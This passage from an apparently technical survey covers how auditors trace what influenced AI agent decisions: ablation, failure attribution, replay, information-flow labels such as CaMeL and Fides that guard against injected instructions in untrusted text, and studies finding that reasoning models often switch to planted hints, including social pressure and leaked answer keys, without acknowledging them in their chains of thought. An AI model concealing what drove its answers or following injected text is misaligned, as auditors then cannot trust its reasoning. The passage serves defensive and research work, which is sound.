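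f(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if part i stays in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity f(v) is the log-odds that the model would give its original response to the shortened prompt. The weight wᵢ estimates how much part i contributed. The fitting method favours formulas in which most weights are zero, so a few dozen ablations can be enough for a much longer list of parts, provided that only a few of them matter.

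ContextCite calculates the probability of an existing response, so it doesn't have to generate new text for each ablation. This saves money and avoids sampling noise, but it requires access to token probabilities. ContextCite also explains why the model produced a particular wording, whereas an auditor may care only whether a differently worded draft would still approve the claim. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), also by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, reduces the cost further by training a method to predict ablation effects from the model's attention weights. Replaying an agent's run without one document, as in *Bridge Evidence*, can reveal effects on the agent's next actions as well as on its answer.

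Random ablation detects redundancy. Suppose o4 approves if it receives the limit from either the lookup result or the instructions, and the auditor independently keeps each copy in half the runs. o4 then always approves when the lookup result is present, and approves half the time when it is absent, because the instructions still supply the limit in half of those runs. The fitted weight for each copy is therefore 0.5, although removing either copy alone would have shown no effect.

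The weights don't show that the copies are substitutes, however. If approval had required *both* the waiver clause and the claimant's rank, the fitted weights for those two would also have been 0.5 each. To distinguish the cases, the auditor has to add a term for the combination. Writing L and S for two inputs and A for approval, the exact formulas are

- either input is enough: A = L + S − LS
- both inputs are necessary: A = LS

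The combination has a weight of −1 when two inputs are substitutes and +1 when they work only together. Adding a term for every pair of 100 thoughts would require 4,950 terms, so an auditor would normally add them only for pairs with similar content, such as two copies of a limit.

### Looking for the step that caused a failure

Developers often start with a failed run and want to know which step to fix. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. A model reads the failed run, the error messages and the correct solution, and proposes a small correction to the first step. The system runs again from there. If it still fails, the model restores the first step and corrects the second, and so on until a run succeeds. To get more examples, Zhang and colleagues also take successful runs, damage one step,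 and keep the new run if it fails.

This produced over 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems. The researchers used the runs to train a small model to identify the step responsible for a failure from the log alone, and report that it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18% on a standard benchmark. Giving the model's feedback to two existing systems improved their performance by 4.8% to 14.2%, which is some evidence that its diagnoses are useful.

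The labels are uncertain because the correcting model knows the solution. It has instructions not to reveal all of it, but a hint in an early step could still fix a run that would otherwise have failed because of a later mistake. The search stops at the first success, so the early step would be labeled as the cause of the failure.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea and gives each step of a failed run a responsibility score. A model proposes three small corrections to the step, and the score is 1 if at least one of them turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. A second procedure chooses the smallest successful edit as the repair.

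| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 173 of 330 |
| MBPP | short Python programs | GPT-5 Chat | 201 of 488 |
| SealQA Hard | questions that need web searches | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 32 of 146 |
| MedBrowseComp | medical questions that need web searches | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 149 of 335 |

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but only some of these repairs were confirmed by replay. For the two web-search benchmarks, a model predicted whether the edited run would have succeeded. The paper's main text describes the GSM8K results as predicted too, but its appendix describes them as re-executed. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each web-search benchmark and found that 90.9% and 86.2% were correct. The model proposing corrections was also given the right answer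 and told not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate on SealQA Hard by 21 percentage points, and the reported rate there was only 21.9%, so the instruction may not have worked very well on that benchmark.

The score also doesn't account for luck. A correction gives the system a second attempt, and second attempts sometimes succeed without any help. If an unchanged rerun from some step would succeed 20% of the time, three reruns would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A step with no special responsibility could therefore get a score of 1 almost half the time. Comparing the corrections with three unchanged reruns would reveal this.

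CausalFlow requires the agent to write its steps in a fixed format so that each step can be edited separately. On GSM8K, the agent got 75.0% of questions right in this format, compared with 88.1% when the model reasoned freely. Because such a format can change how well a system works, an auditor who introduces one only for the audit is testing a different system from the one the company used.

Some failures may have no responsible step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed failed runs from τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks. After each change the agent had made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. They found a point of no return in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing,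 when it could still have succeeded. The share of failures with a point of no return was 2.3% in retail tasks and 36.4% in airline tasks, and it reached 87.4% for a different model on telecom tasks in a newer version of the benchmark.

This definition is stricter than AgenTracer's. If an agent gives up too early, AgenTracer could replace the last step with a better one, get a success and call that step decisive, whereas Naagarajan and Streif would find no decisive step. Both definitions are reasonable, but a company that wants to know whether an agent did irreversible damage needs the stricter one.

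### Reading the log without running anything

Replay takes so much computation that many people would prefer to give the log to a model and ask which step went wrong. The usual test of this approach is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark in which people marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. In the version that Naagarajan and Streif used, one part contains 126 failures of automatically generated agent systems, and the other contains 58 failures of hand-crafted ones.

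The best results in the original study were 25.5% of steps correct on the generated systems and 8.8% on the hand-crafted ones. The 8.8% is lower than the roughly 12% that Naagarajan and Streif got by always naming the last step without reading the log. Models are much better at naming the right agent than the right step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o chose the right agent in 59.77% of the hand-crafted cases but the right step in only 6.90%.

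Results have improved since. With Claude Opus 5, the method in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) correctly identified the step responsible for the failure in 55.20% of cases on the generated systems and 29.31% on the hand-crafted ones. This is better than guessing without reading the log, but even a correct answer shows only that the model agreed with a human who had read the log and hadn't rerun anything either.

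Benchmarks built by replay avoid that last problem. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly repeating the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. As *ReCast* (2026) describes, the benchmark includes only errors that turned success into failure, which is good evidence that each one mattered.

But inserting errors can leave clues to where they were inserted. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of one agent in the benchmark and found that its written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error in 310 of them. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, given the whole log, was right 58.8% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by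 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of models without this training fell by at most 9. In a second agent's runs, the reasoning didn't stop at the error, but a simple word-based classifier that processed one step at a time found the error in 95.2% of cases. AgenTracer's training data also include inserted errors, so its small model might have learned similar shortcuts.

### The ALFWorld audit

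Similarly, developers who train agents want to reward the steps that contributed to success, and many estimate which steps those were from signals that take little compute to produce. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) compared three such signals with replay: a judge model's score, the agent's own confidence when it acted, and implicit credit, which depends on the probability that the agent's own model assigns to an action when given the outcome.

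The agent used the small model Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. From each step of 50 runs, Zhang ran the task to the end at least three times with the agent's original action, and at least three times with each of four different actions drawn from the same model. Zhang measured the effect of a step as the success rate after the original action minus the success rate after the alternatives.

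The model didn't produce four usable alternatives in 300 draws at 13.1% of the 2,034 steps tested, so the audit has no result for those steps. For a Llama model of similar size, the figure was 26.8%. Tests that redraw actions provide little evidence about steps where the model nearly always does the same thing. Of the first model's 1,768 remaining steps, 30.5% showed some difference in success.

Each of these measurements is imprecise. If all three repeats of an action fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 63%, because at that rate three failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.37³). The real effect could therefore be large even when the measured effect is zero. The opposite error is also possible, because Zhang counted every nonzero difference as an effect without checking whether it could be due to chance.

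The first version of the paper concluded that none of the three signals identified the important steps better than chance. The rank correlation with replay was 0.02 for implicit credit and 0.11 for the judge, and neither was distinguishable from the same scores in shuffled order. Implicit credit mostly followed the action's original probability. The judge did slightly better on another measure, matching replay on the direction of a step's effect in 84 of 139 cases (60.4%).

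A more cautious revised version reports modest agreement between the judge and replay, and casts doubt on how well replay itself ranks steps. Effect sizes from a second, independent set of replays correlated fairly well with those from the first (0.736), but the rank correlation was only 0.330. If replay doesn't reproduce its own ranking, a signal's failure to match that ranking is weaker evidence against the signal. The audit still gives no good reason to trust these signals as evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that they are worthless.

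The revised version also shows why the choice of comparison matters. At steps chosen with the help of the credit scores, switching to an alternative action raised the success rate by 8.54 percentage points over repeating the original action. But switching actions at randomly chosen steps also helped, so this gain alone doesn't show that the scores identified better steps to change. The advantage of the chosen steps over the random ones was 3.33 points, too small for Zhang to distinguish from zero.

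### When a rerun differs from the original

All of these tests assume that the restored run is the same system in the same state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. The copies of each state had identical hashes and always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

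The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. All five copies started from the same wrong position, so comparing them with one another did not reveal the problem. Checking only the final results would also have missed the differences, because the script retried each failed call until it worked and the final result was always the same. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position as well, every copy matched the original run. They recommend that anyone who explains a failure by replay first continue an unedited copy, compare it with the original and report how often the two agree.

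Model calls are harder to reproduce. Even at temperature 0, a provider's servers can return different text for the same prompt, because small rounding errors depend on which other requests the server is processing. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a hosted model at temperature 1, they could compare only four pairs of responses, and none matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs is a tiny sample, but the result agrees with Shah's account that a local model with a fixed seed repeats its output exactly and hosted models don't.

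This matters fairly little for comparing approval rates, as long as the unchanged and edited runs use the same model at about the same time. But it prevents the auditor from replaying the original random draws to test whether the file changed this particular decision. Shah's software reports how often a rerun chooses the recorded action, so a reader can judge how faithful the replay was.

Retired models are a bigger obstacle. If the provider has withdrawn the model that decided the hotel claim, a replay on its successor shows only how the successor treats senior managers. The auditor can check whether the successor's unchanged reruns resemble the old records, but two models with the same approval rate could respond differently when the file is missing. A company can keep a copy of a model with public weights. For a hosted model, it can run ablation tests before the model is withdrawn and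 store the results, at least for the types of decision people are likely to challenge.

Tools that change the outside world need different precautions. If o8 also sent a payment order, forty reruns could pay the employee forty times. Shah does not cover such tools and uses simulated ones instead. *AgentCheck* (2026) places a layer between the agent and its tools that records the calls and can replace a tool's response with a faulty one to test how the agent reacts. The same design could return the recorded response whenever a rerun repeats a recorded request, instead of calling the tool again. But an edited run may make a request that is not in the log. For example, o4 might ask for the claimant's budget code if it did not have the staff file. The auditor would then need a working copy of the database as it stood on the day of the original run, or a simulated answer, which could itself affect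 the result.

Editing an agent's history also doesn't undo the agent's actions. If an agent mistakenly deleted a file and the auditor removes the deletion from its history, the agent continues with the file missing and nothing to explain why. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that this tests only the effect of what the agent reads. To include the effect of the deletion, the auditor has to restart from before the mistake or restore the file as well. The difference can be large. In a test they cite, coding agents worked on several bugs one after another. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

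## Limiting what each step can see

Replay needs many model calls and usually gives only an estimate. A designer can get a firmer result by giving each step only what it needs. When a step receives only a few named inputs, most thoughts have no path to its output. If the record is complete, a missing path is good evidence that a thought didn't influence the output, whereas the presence of a path is not good evidence that it did.

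### The hotel claim without the staff file

Suppose the company redesigns the hotel pipeline. The lookup o3 still fetches the claimant's file because the payment software needs the bank account number in it, but the harness sends t3 only to that software. The drafting calls receive the policy, the claimed rate, the claim with its receipt, and their standing instructions.

The twelve-arrow graph loses the arrows t3 → t4 and t3 → t5, so no path leads from t3 to the answer. If the record is complete, the file's text can't have affected either draft, the scores, the choice between the drafts or the answer. This conclusion requires no reruns and applies to this particular decision.

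The claimant's seniority could still have had an effect, for example through a job title on the claim form or a receipt for an executive suite. If the claimant runs the company, the model might recognise the name from its training. The drafting calls might also have access to a shared folder or notes on past claims that mention the rank. The company can reduce these risks by having code copy only the dates, amounts and receipt lines into the prompt, but o4 can then no longer detect anything odd in the rest of the claim.

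The file could also affect the decision without entering a prompt, for example if the harness used it to choose which model drafts the answer. An auditor can find a rule like that by reading the harness's code, which is much easier than working out how a file affected a model's output.

Withholding the file can also make decisions worse. If the policy lets assessors waive the itemised receipt for senior managers, a drafting call that isn't given the claimant's rank will refuse some valid claims.

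### Separate contexts for separate questions

Early work on isolated steps dealt with reasoning problems. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) divides each step of a logic problem between two model calls. The selection call receives the question and all the facts so far, and picks a few of them. The inference call receives only those facts, without the question or the earlier steps, and writes one new fact. The software adds the new fact to the list and repeats both calls a fixed number of times. The last new fact is the answer.

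In one example, the question is what colour Greg is, and the facts include that Greg is a lion. The selection call picks "Brian is a lion" and "Brian is white", and the inference call concludes that lions are often white. In the next round, the model applies this conclusion to Greg. A reader can see which facts each conclusion came from. The selection call can't invent facts, because the software has the model score the given facts and picks the most probable one. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), a follow-up, kept the rule that selections must come from the given context.

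On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters got 58.75% right with this method, 41.32% with a chain of thought and 2.94% when it answered directly. The 2.94% figure makes the method look better than it is, because the same model got 57.31% right without any written reasoning when it could choose from a list of possible answers.

Creswell and colleagues describe the resulting reasoning as causal, because the inference call can't bypass the selected facts. But the selection call sees the question, so it could pick facts that lead to an answer the model already tends to give. The inference call can also draw on what the model learned in training. A larger model did worse than the small one at choosing from a list. Creswell and colleagues suggest that it may have relied more on its prior knowledge than on the facts in the prompt, but they didn't test this.

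*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether separate contexts help. One call split a question into subquestions, other calls answered these without seeing the original question, and a final call used their answers to answer the original question. For comparison, the model also wrote subquestions and answers within a single call. The tests used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model with the same base as Claude 1.3.

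| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to mistakes inserted in the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Higher sensitivity means the final answer relied more on the written reasoning. Most of the improvement on inserted mistakes came from the subquestion format, since it also appeared in a single context. Only separating the contexts protected against bias. A biased prompt might contain a wrong answer suggested by the user, and a call that never receives the suggestion can't follow it. The remaining loss of 3.6 points could have come from the calls that write the subquestions and the final answer, because both see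 the full question. Accuracy was 4.2 points lower with separate contexts than with a chain of thought.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested isolation on newer models, but measured task completion rather than the faithfulness of reasoning. In one test, browser agents had to comment or vote on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, some of which contained misleading instructions. Hiding all user-written text from the planning model raised the share of completed tasks in seven of eight combinations of model and website, and left it unchanged in the eighth. With o4-mini on Reddit, the share rose from 36.1% to 63.9%. These tasks suit isolation unusually well, because the agent could comment or vote without reading the posts.

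### Labels that travel with data

In a large system, checking every path is slow. Information-flow control, an older technique from computer security, attaches the relevant part of the record to the data itself. It works in three steps:

1. Each input gets a label when it enters the system.
2. Each output inherits the combined labels of everything that went into it.
3. Before an action with consequences, software checks the label against a rule and allows or blocks the action.

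Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. If z comes from x and y, then

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ℓ gives the label and ⊔ combines two labels so that every restriction in either still applies. One untrusted input therefore makes the output untrusted, and only people allowed to read every input may read the output.

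In the original hotel pipeline, the labels might be as follows.

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t1, the policy | trusted | all staff |
| The claim and its receipt | untrusted | the claimant and the finance team |
| t2, the claimed rate | untrusted | the claimant and the finance team |
| t3, the staff file | trusted | the personnel and finance teams |
| t4, the approving draft | untrusted | the finance team |
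| t7, the answer | untrusted | the finance team |

The answer inherits the restrictions on the staff file even if it contains nothing from the file, so a strict rule would stop the company from telling the employee about the decision. In the redesigned pipeline, the drafting calls don't receive t3, so the claimant is allowed to read the answer.

A label summarizes a dependency graph. The label on t4 shows that some untrusted source could have affected the draft, but not which source or by what route. Like the full graph, a label is less informative when an agent keeps its whole conversation history, because each output then depends on everything before it. Once such an agent has read one untrusted web page, all its later outputs are labelled untrusted, a problem security researchers call label creep.

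### CaMeL and Fides

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues) and Fides (Costa and colleagues), limit label creep by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Both build on a pattern Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and a second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools.

In CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planning model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as restricted Python code. An interpreter runs the code and calls the tools. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted document, the quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter stores it in a variable labelled with its sources and permitted readers. A policy checks these labels before each tool call.

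For the hotel claim, the plan might be to look up the limit, extract the rate, check whether the receipt is itemised and compare the figures. The planning model would write this plan before any model read the claim, so an auditor could rule out the claim's text as an influence on the plan. The text could still affect the extracted values, and their labels would show that.

Fides is more flexible. It hides a tool result in a variable only if showing the result would add a restriction to the planning model's context. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or open it and accept the extra restriction on everything that follows. It can also have the quarantined model answer a question about the hidden text, with the answer limited to a fixed format such as yes or no.

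A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and Fides can include this limit in the label. A call that receives only a yes or no on whether a receipt is itemised gets no clues about the claimant's rank from the receipt's wording. But one bit is enough to decide the claim, so the limit restricts the kind of information that gets through without limiting its influence on the decision.

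Costa and colleagues measured how much these limits reduce task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. These are the percentages of tasks completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking the system.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | Fides, label checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
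| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Label creep accounts for most of the drop in the second column, because the checks block actions after the agent has read something untrusted. Fides recovers some of this drop but still completes far fewer tasks than an agent without checks. Most of its loss remains when the checks are off and nothing is blocked. In that setting, Fides averaged 60.6%, 23.7 points below the ordinary agent. (The paper's introduction gives a loss of only 6.3%, which doesn't match its GPT-4o results.) GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or made unnecessary tool calls. The stronger model o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks with Fides, against 41% for GPT-4o, so part of the loss should shrink as models improve.

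Hiding text will still prevent agents from completing some tasks, because those tasks depend on it. An agent can't carry out the items on a to-do list without knowing what they are. Costa and colleagues count more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks as this kind.

Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from such designs at up to 30% on AgentDojo, but argue that the usual comparison is unfair because the labelled agent may not take any action that breaks the rules, while the ordinary agent can act without asking anyone. In practice, many companies make an ordinary agent ask a person before every action with consequences. With o3-mini, such an agent completed 24.3% of tasks without asking, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 59.1% for Prudentia, a version of Fides whose planning model knows the rules. This is a good argument for labels where people would otherwise approve each action, but it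 is less relevant to a company that would let its agent act freely.

Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of untrusted text, which then counts as trusted. One endorsement of a ten-item list can replace ten separate approvals. The new label reflects that person's judgement rather than the text's origin, so the trace needs to record who endorsed the text and its previous label.

Even with correct labels, Fides doesn't capture every influence on a decision. Costa and colleagues guarantee control only over direct flows of data, because controlling what an agent's choice of actions reveals would block too much. For example, if private information leads an agent not to send a payment, there is no payment to label, so the labels don't show that influence.

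A record can also correctly show what influenced a decision even when the decision is poor. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw a large amount and changed the password without opening the hidden description. The labels correctly showed that the description had no influence, although a careful person would have read it first.

### Dropping labels that made no difference

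The alternative is to show a model everything and then work out which labels its output needs. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, first run the model on all the documents C and get an output y. For each less restrictive label, they keep only the documents C′ that the label allows, and check whether

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ

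Here x is the prompt, λ is a chosen tolerance, and U is higher when the model assigns the output a higher probability. If the difference is small enough, the software runs the model again on C′ alone and returns the *new* output with the less restrictive label. If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, this takes one comparison, however many documents there are.

The second run gives this method an advantage over ordinary ablation. Suppose the test shows that the approving draft is nearly as likely without the staff file. The pipeline then discards that draft and writes another from the remaining inputs, so the file's text can't shape the new draft through the prompt. The file still has a little influence through selection, because it may have affected the first draft and therefore whether that draft passed the test.

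Siddiqui and colleagues report that, on each of three datasets, the method found the exact label in at least 75% of cases and a less restrictive label than usual in at least 50%. In more than 85% of cases involving agent conversations, its label was less restrictive than the one obtained by asking the model itself. They prove that the method finds every label that can't be relaxed any further, but the proof assumes that adding a document never makes the output a worse fit. They acknowledge that real models don't always behave this way.

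In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead estimate which inputs mattered after the output has been written. Their software measures how strongly the language model attended to each input while writing. From these measurements, a small statistical model trained on labelled examples estimates whether the output used each input. They set the threshold so that the software should miss only about 1% of real uses.

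The main test used prompts from 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories and four small open models. Only 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output, so the cautious assumption that every input matters was right for about seven in eight. At the 1% threshold, Sightline removed 43.9–65.6% of the false links. In a separate test on an agent, with a 5% threshold, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of real uses.

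Real links greatly outnumber false ones, so even with a 1% miss rate, a noticeable share of the links Sightline removes can be real. Suppose 87 of 100 inputs matter. Sightline would remove about one of those 87 links and six to nine of the 13 false ones, so roughly one in ten of the removed links would be real. An auditor who treats a removed link as proof of no influence would be wrong about that often.

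Xu and colleagues show that deleting one input at a time can do much worse than Sightline. When a prompt contained two extra copies of the same content, deleting the original scored only 54.0 to 68.8 at distinguishing it from irrelevant text, on a scale where 50 is guessing. Sightline scored at least 99.0. Among 84 real influences that one substitution failed to reveal but another did, deletion found 46.4% and Sightline found 79.8%, so Sightline still missed about 20% of these difficult cases.

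The training examples are a bigger concern for the hotel claim. Three language models read each prompt and output and labelled which inputs had been used. They could easily detect a copied figure, but would probably have difficulty detecting that a claimant's rank had influenced a draft that discusses only the nightly limit. The 1% miss rate is measured against their labels, so an auditor shouldn't rely on it when checking for unstated favouritism.

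### Tracing influence after the run

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, which reconstructs influence from a finished log. It starts with an action that matters, such as sending a report, and looks for outside sources that affected it in any of three ways:

- **Content:** the action repeats something from the source, perhaps reworded. NeuroTaint compares both the wording and the meaning.
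- **Decision:** the source changed which action the agent took, although none of its text appears there. NeuroTaint removes or neutralises the source and assesses whether the agent would still have taken the action.
- **Memory:** the agent saved something from the source and used it in a later session. NeuroTaint stores the origin with the saved text, so the connection survives after the first session ends.

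The check on decisions covers influence that tracing the text would miss. For example, the staff file could have led a pipeline to skip a fraud check without any of the file's words appearing elsewhere.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they built from 20 agent frameworks. It found 93.5% of the real connections, and 92.1% of the connections it reported were real. Its combined score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a method based on Fides. The comparison favours NeuroTaint, because Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios around the three kinds of influence it detects, while Fides was built to block actions, not to explain them afterwards. The result still shows that paths alone are a poor guide to which source mattered, and that even a method designed for the task misses some real connections.

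Some related methods look for outside text that has redirected an agent. *AgentTracer* (2026) works backwards from an incident to find the source and rebuild the chain of events. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* describes CausalTrace, which turns a log into a causal graph. Its arrows show where data went, where one step relied on another's trustworthiness, and where one action made another possible. CausalTrace then calculates whether the harmful outcome would still have occurred if the suspect text had been blocked. To recover the whole chain, it slices the graph in both directions, much as Weiser sliced programs. A wrong or missing arrow can make the calculation wrong, so replaying the agent without the text would be a stronger test.

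*AttriGuard* (2026) checks whether the user's task would still justify an action if outside text could supply facts and details but not direct what the agent does. The distinction between supplying facts and directing actions also matters in ordinary audits. A receipt should influence a hotel claim by showing what the employee paid, not by telling the pipeline to approve the claim. A record that shows only whether the receipt affected the outcome would treat these two kinds of influence alike.

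### Coarse records and precise ones

An auditor with a complete record of every possible link can rule out influence even where someone may have tried to disguise it. Statistical pruning does not allow this. Sightline's miss rate is valid only if new calls resemble those used to set the threshold, and someone trying to hide an influence would have good reason to make their calls different.

Errors also accumulate along a path. If each real link independently has a 1% chance of being removed, a path of ten links has about a 10% chance of losing at least one. At 5% per link, the chance is about 40%. An auditor tracing a long agent run could easily lose an important connection unless another path carries the same influence.

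Precision matters mostly for practical reasons. A record that links everything to everything doesn't help an investigator decide where to start, and blocking every action that carries an untrusted label makes an agent much less useful. Too many warnings can also make a system less safe because, as Kolluri and colleagues point out, people who receive frequent approval requests may start agreeing without careful thought.

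A live system has to choose one rule for blocking actions, but a stored record can keep both the full and the filtered sets of links. The harness can save every link and mark the ones that a method such as Sightline classifies as unimportant, along with the method's error rate. An investigator can start with the unmarked links and check the full set before clearing anyone. If the harness deletes the marked links, that check may be impossible.

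If a step doesn't need an input, withholding it avoids the choice between a precise record and a safe one. Withholding the staff file, for example, makes the record both precise and safe about that file, and the step loses little if rank has no place in the decision. The company can't withhold the receipt from every step, because one of them has to read it. For inputs like that, the company has to accept a coarse record, a fallible estimate, or a narrow question to a quarantined model, which might miss something important.

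## What happens inside a single model call

The execution trace and the dependency record show what goes into the drafting call o4 and what comes out, but not what happens in between. The inputs are the policy, the rate and the staff file, and the output is the approving draft t4. If o4 uses a reasoning model, it also produces a chain of thought, in which the model works through the problem in writing before it answers. An auditor who can read that text will naturally check whether it mentions the claimant's rank.

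The model generates a chain of thought one token at a time, just as it generates the draft, so the chain of thought is not a log written by software. Choosing each token takes calculations across many layers, but only the chosen token appears in the text. Training mostly rewards chains of thought that end in correct answers and doesn't normally compare the text with those calculations. Any link that an auditor takes from the text is therefore what Wang and colleagues call "declared".

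The text can still affect the answer, because the model calculates each new token from everything before it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt P to the answer A, one through the chain of thought C (P → C → A) and a shortcut that bypasses it (P → A). It treats reasoning as faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the chain of thought. This isn't quite enough for an auditor, because influence can pass through C without a reader of C seeing it. For example, the staff file might change what o4 writes about the receipt without the words "senior manager" appearing.

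### Planted hints

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a wrong answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

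Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
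| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained almost none of the variation. Models were less likely to acknowledge social pressure than an invitation to break rules. Because a claimant's rank is more like a professor's opinion than a stolen answer key, this suggests that a model may be less likely to acknowledge the influence of rank in the hotel claim.

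The rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59% for it and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition, and the model may have changed between studies. Even on identical cases, a second classifier that started with keywords gave an overall rate of 82.6%, while the judge gave 69.7%. For the professor hint, the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%, respectively.

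The count may also include answers that switched by chance, because Young ran each question only once without a hint and once with each hint. The hint didn't influence those answers, so the model had nothing to acknowledge, and counting them makes the model look less faithful than it is.

In a rough keyword search, Young found acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and have little room for it. Either way, an auditor who receives only the answer loses most of this evidence.

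### Hints that arrive through a tool

These experiments put the hint next to the question, but in a pipeline the suspicious information often comes from a lookup. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the location matters. Its 5,100 samples include questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's political leaning. This evidence was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. The same text appeared in the user's message in some samples and as the result of a tool call in others.

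A chain of thought counted as open only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer, since a model can mention a preference without saying that it is following it. On all 15 models tested, chains of thought were open less often for tool results than for user messages, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They were also open less often for raw material than for summaries. Answers that matched the preference without a stated decision were 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the information came from a tool.

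Some of those matches may be coincidences. Each question has two sides, and Gema and colleagues tested evidence for both, so a model that ignored the evidence and always took a side would match it half the time. The actual rates were 43% to 58%. The evidence probably did have an effect, because answers that took neither side would lower the rate expected by chance. But if tool results had less influence than user messages, more of the matches would be coincidences, and in those cases there would be no influence to mention in the chain of thought. The gap could therefore partly reflect weaker influence from tool results.

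A system prompt telling the model to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about user messages. Telling o4 to "say which inputs you relied on" would produce more statements about inputs, but the auditor would still have to test them.

### Resampling a single sentence

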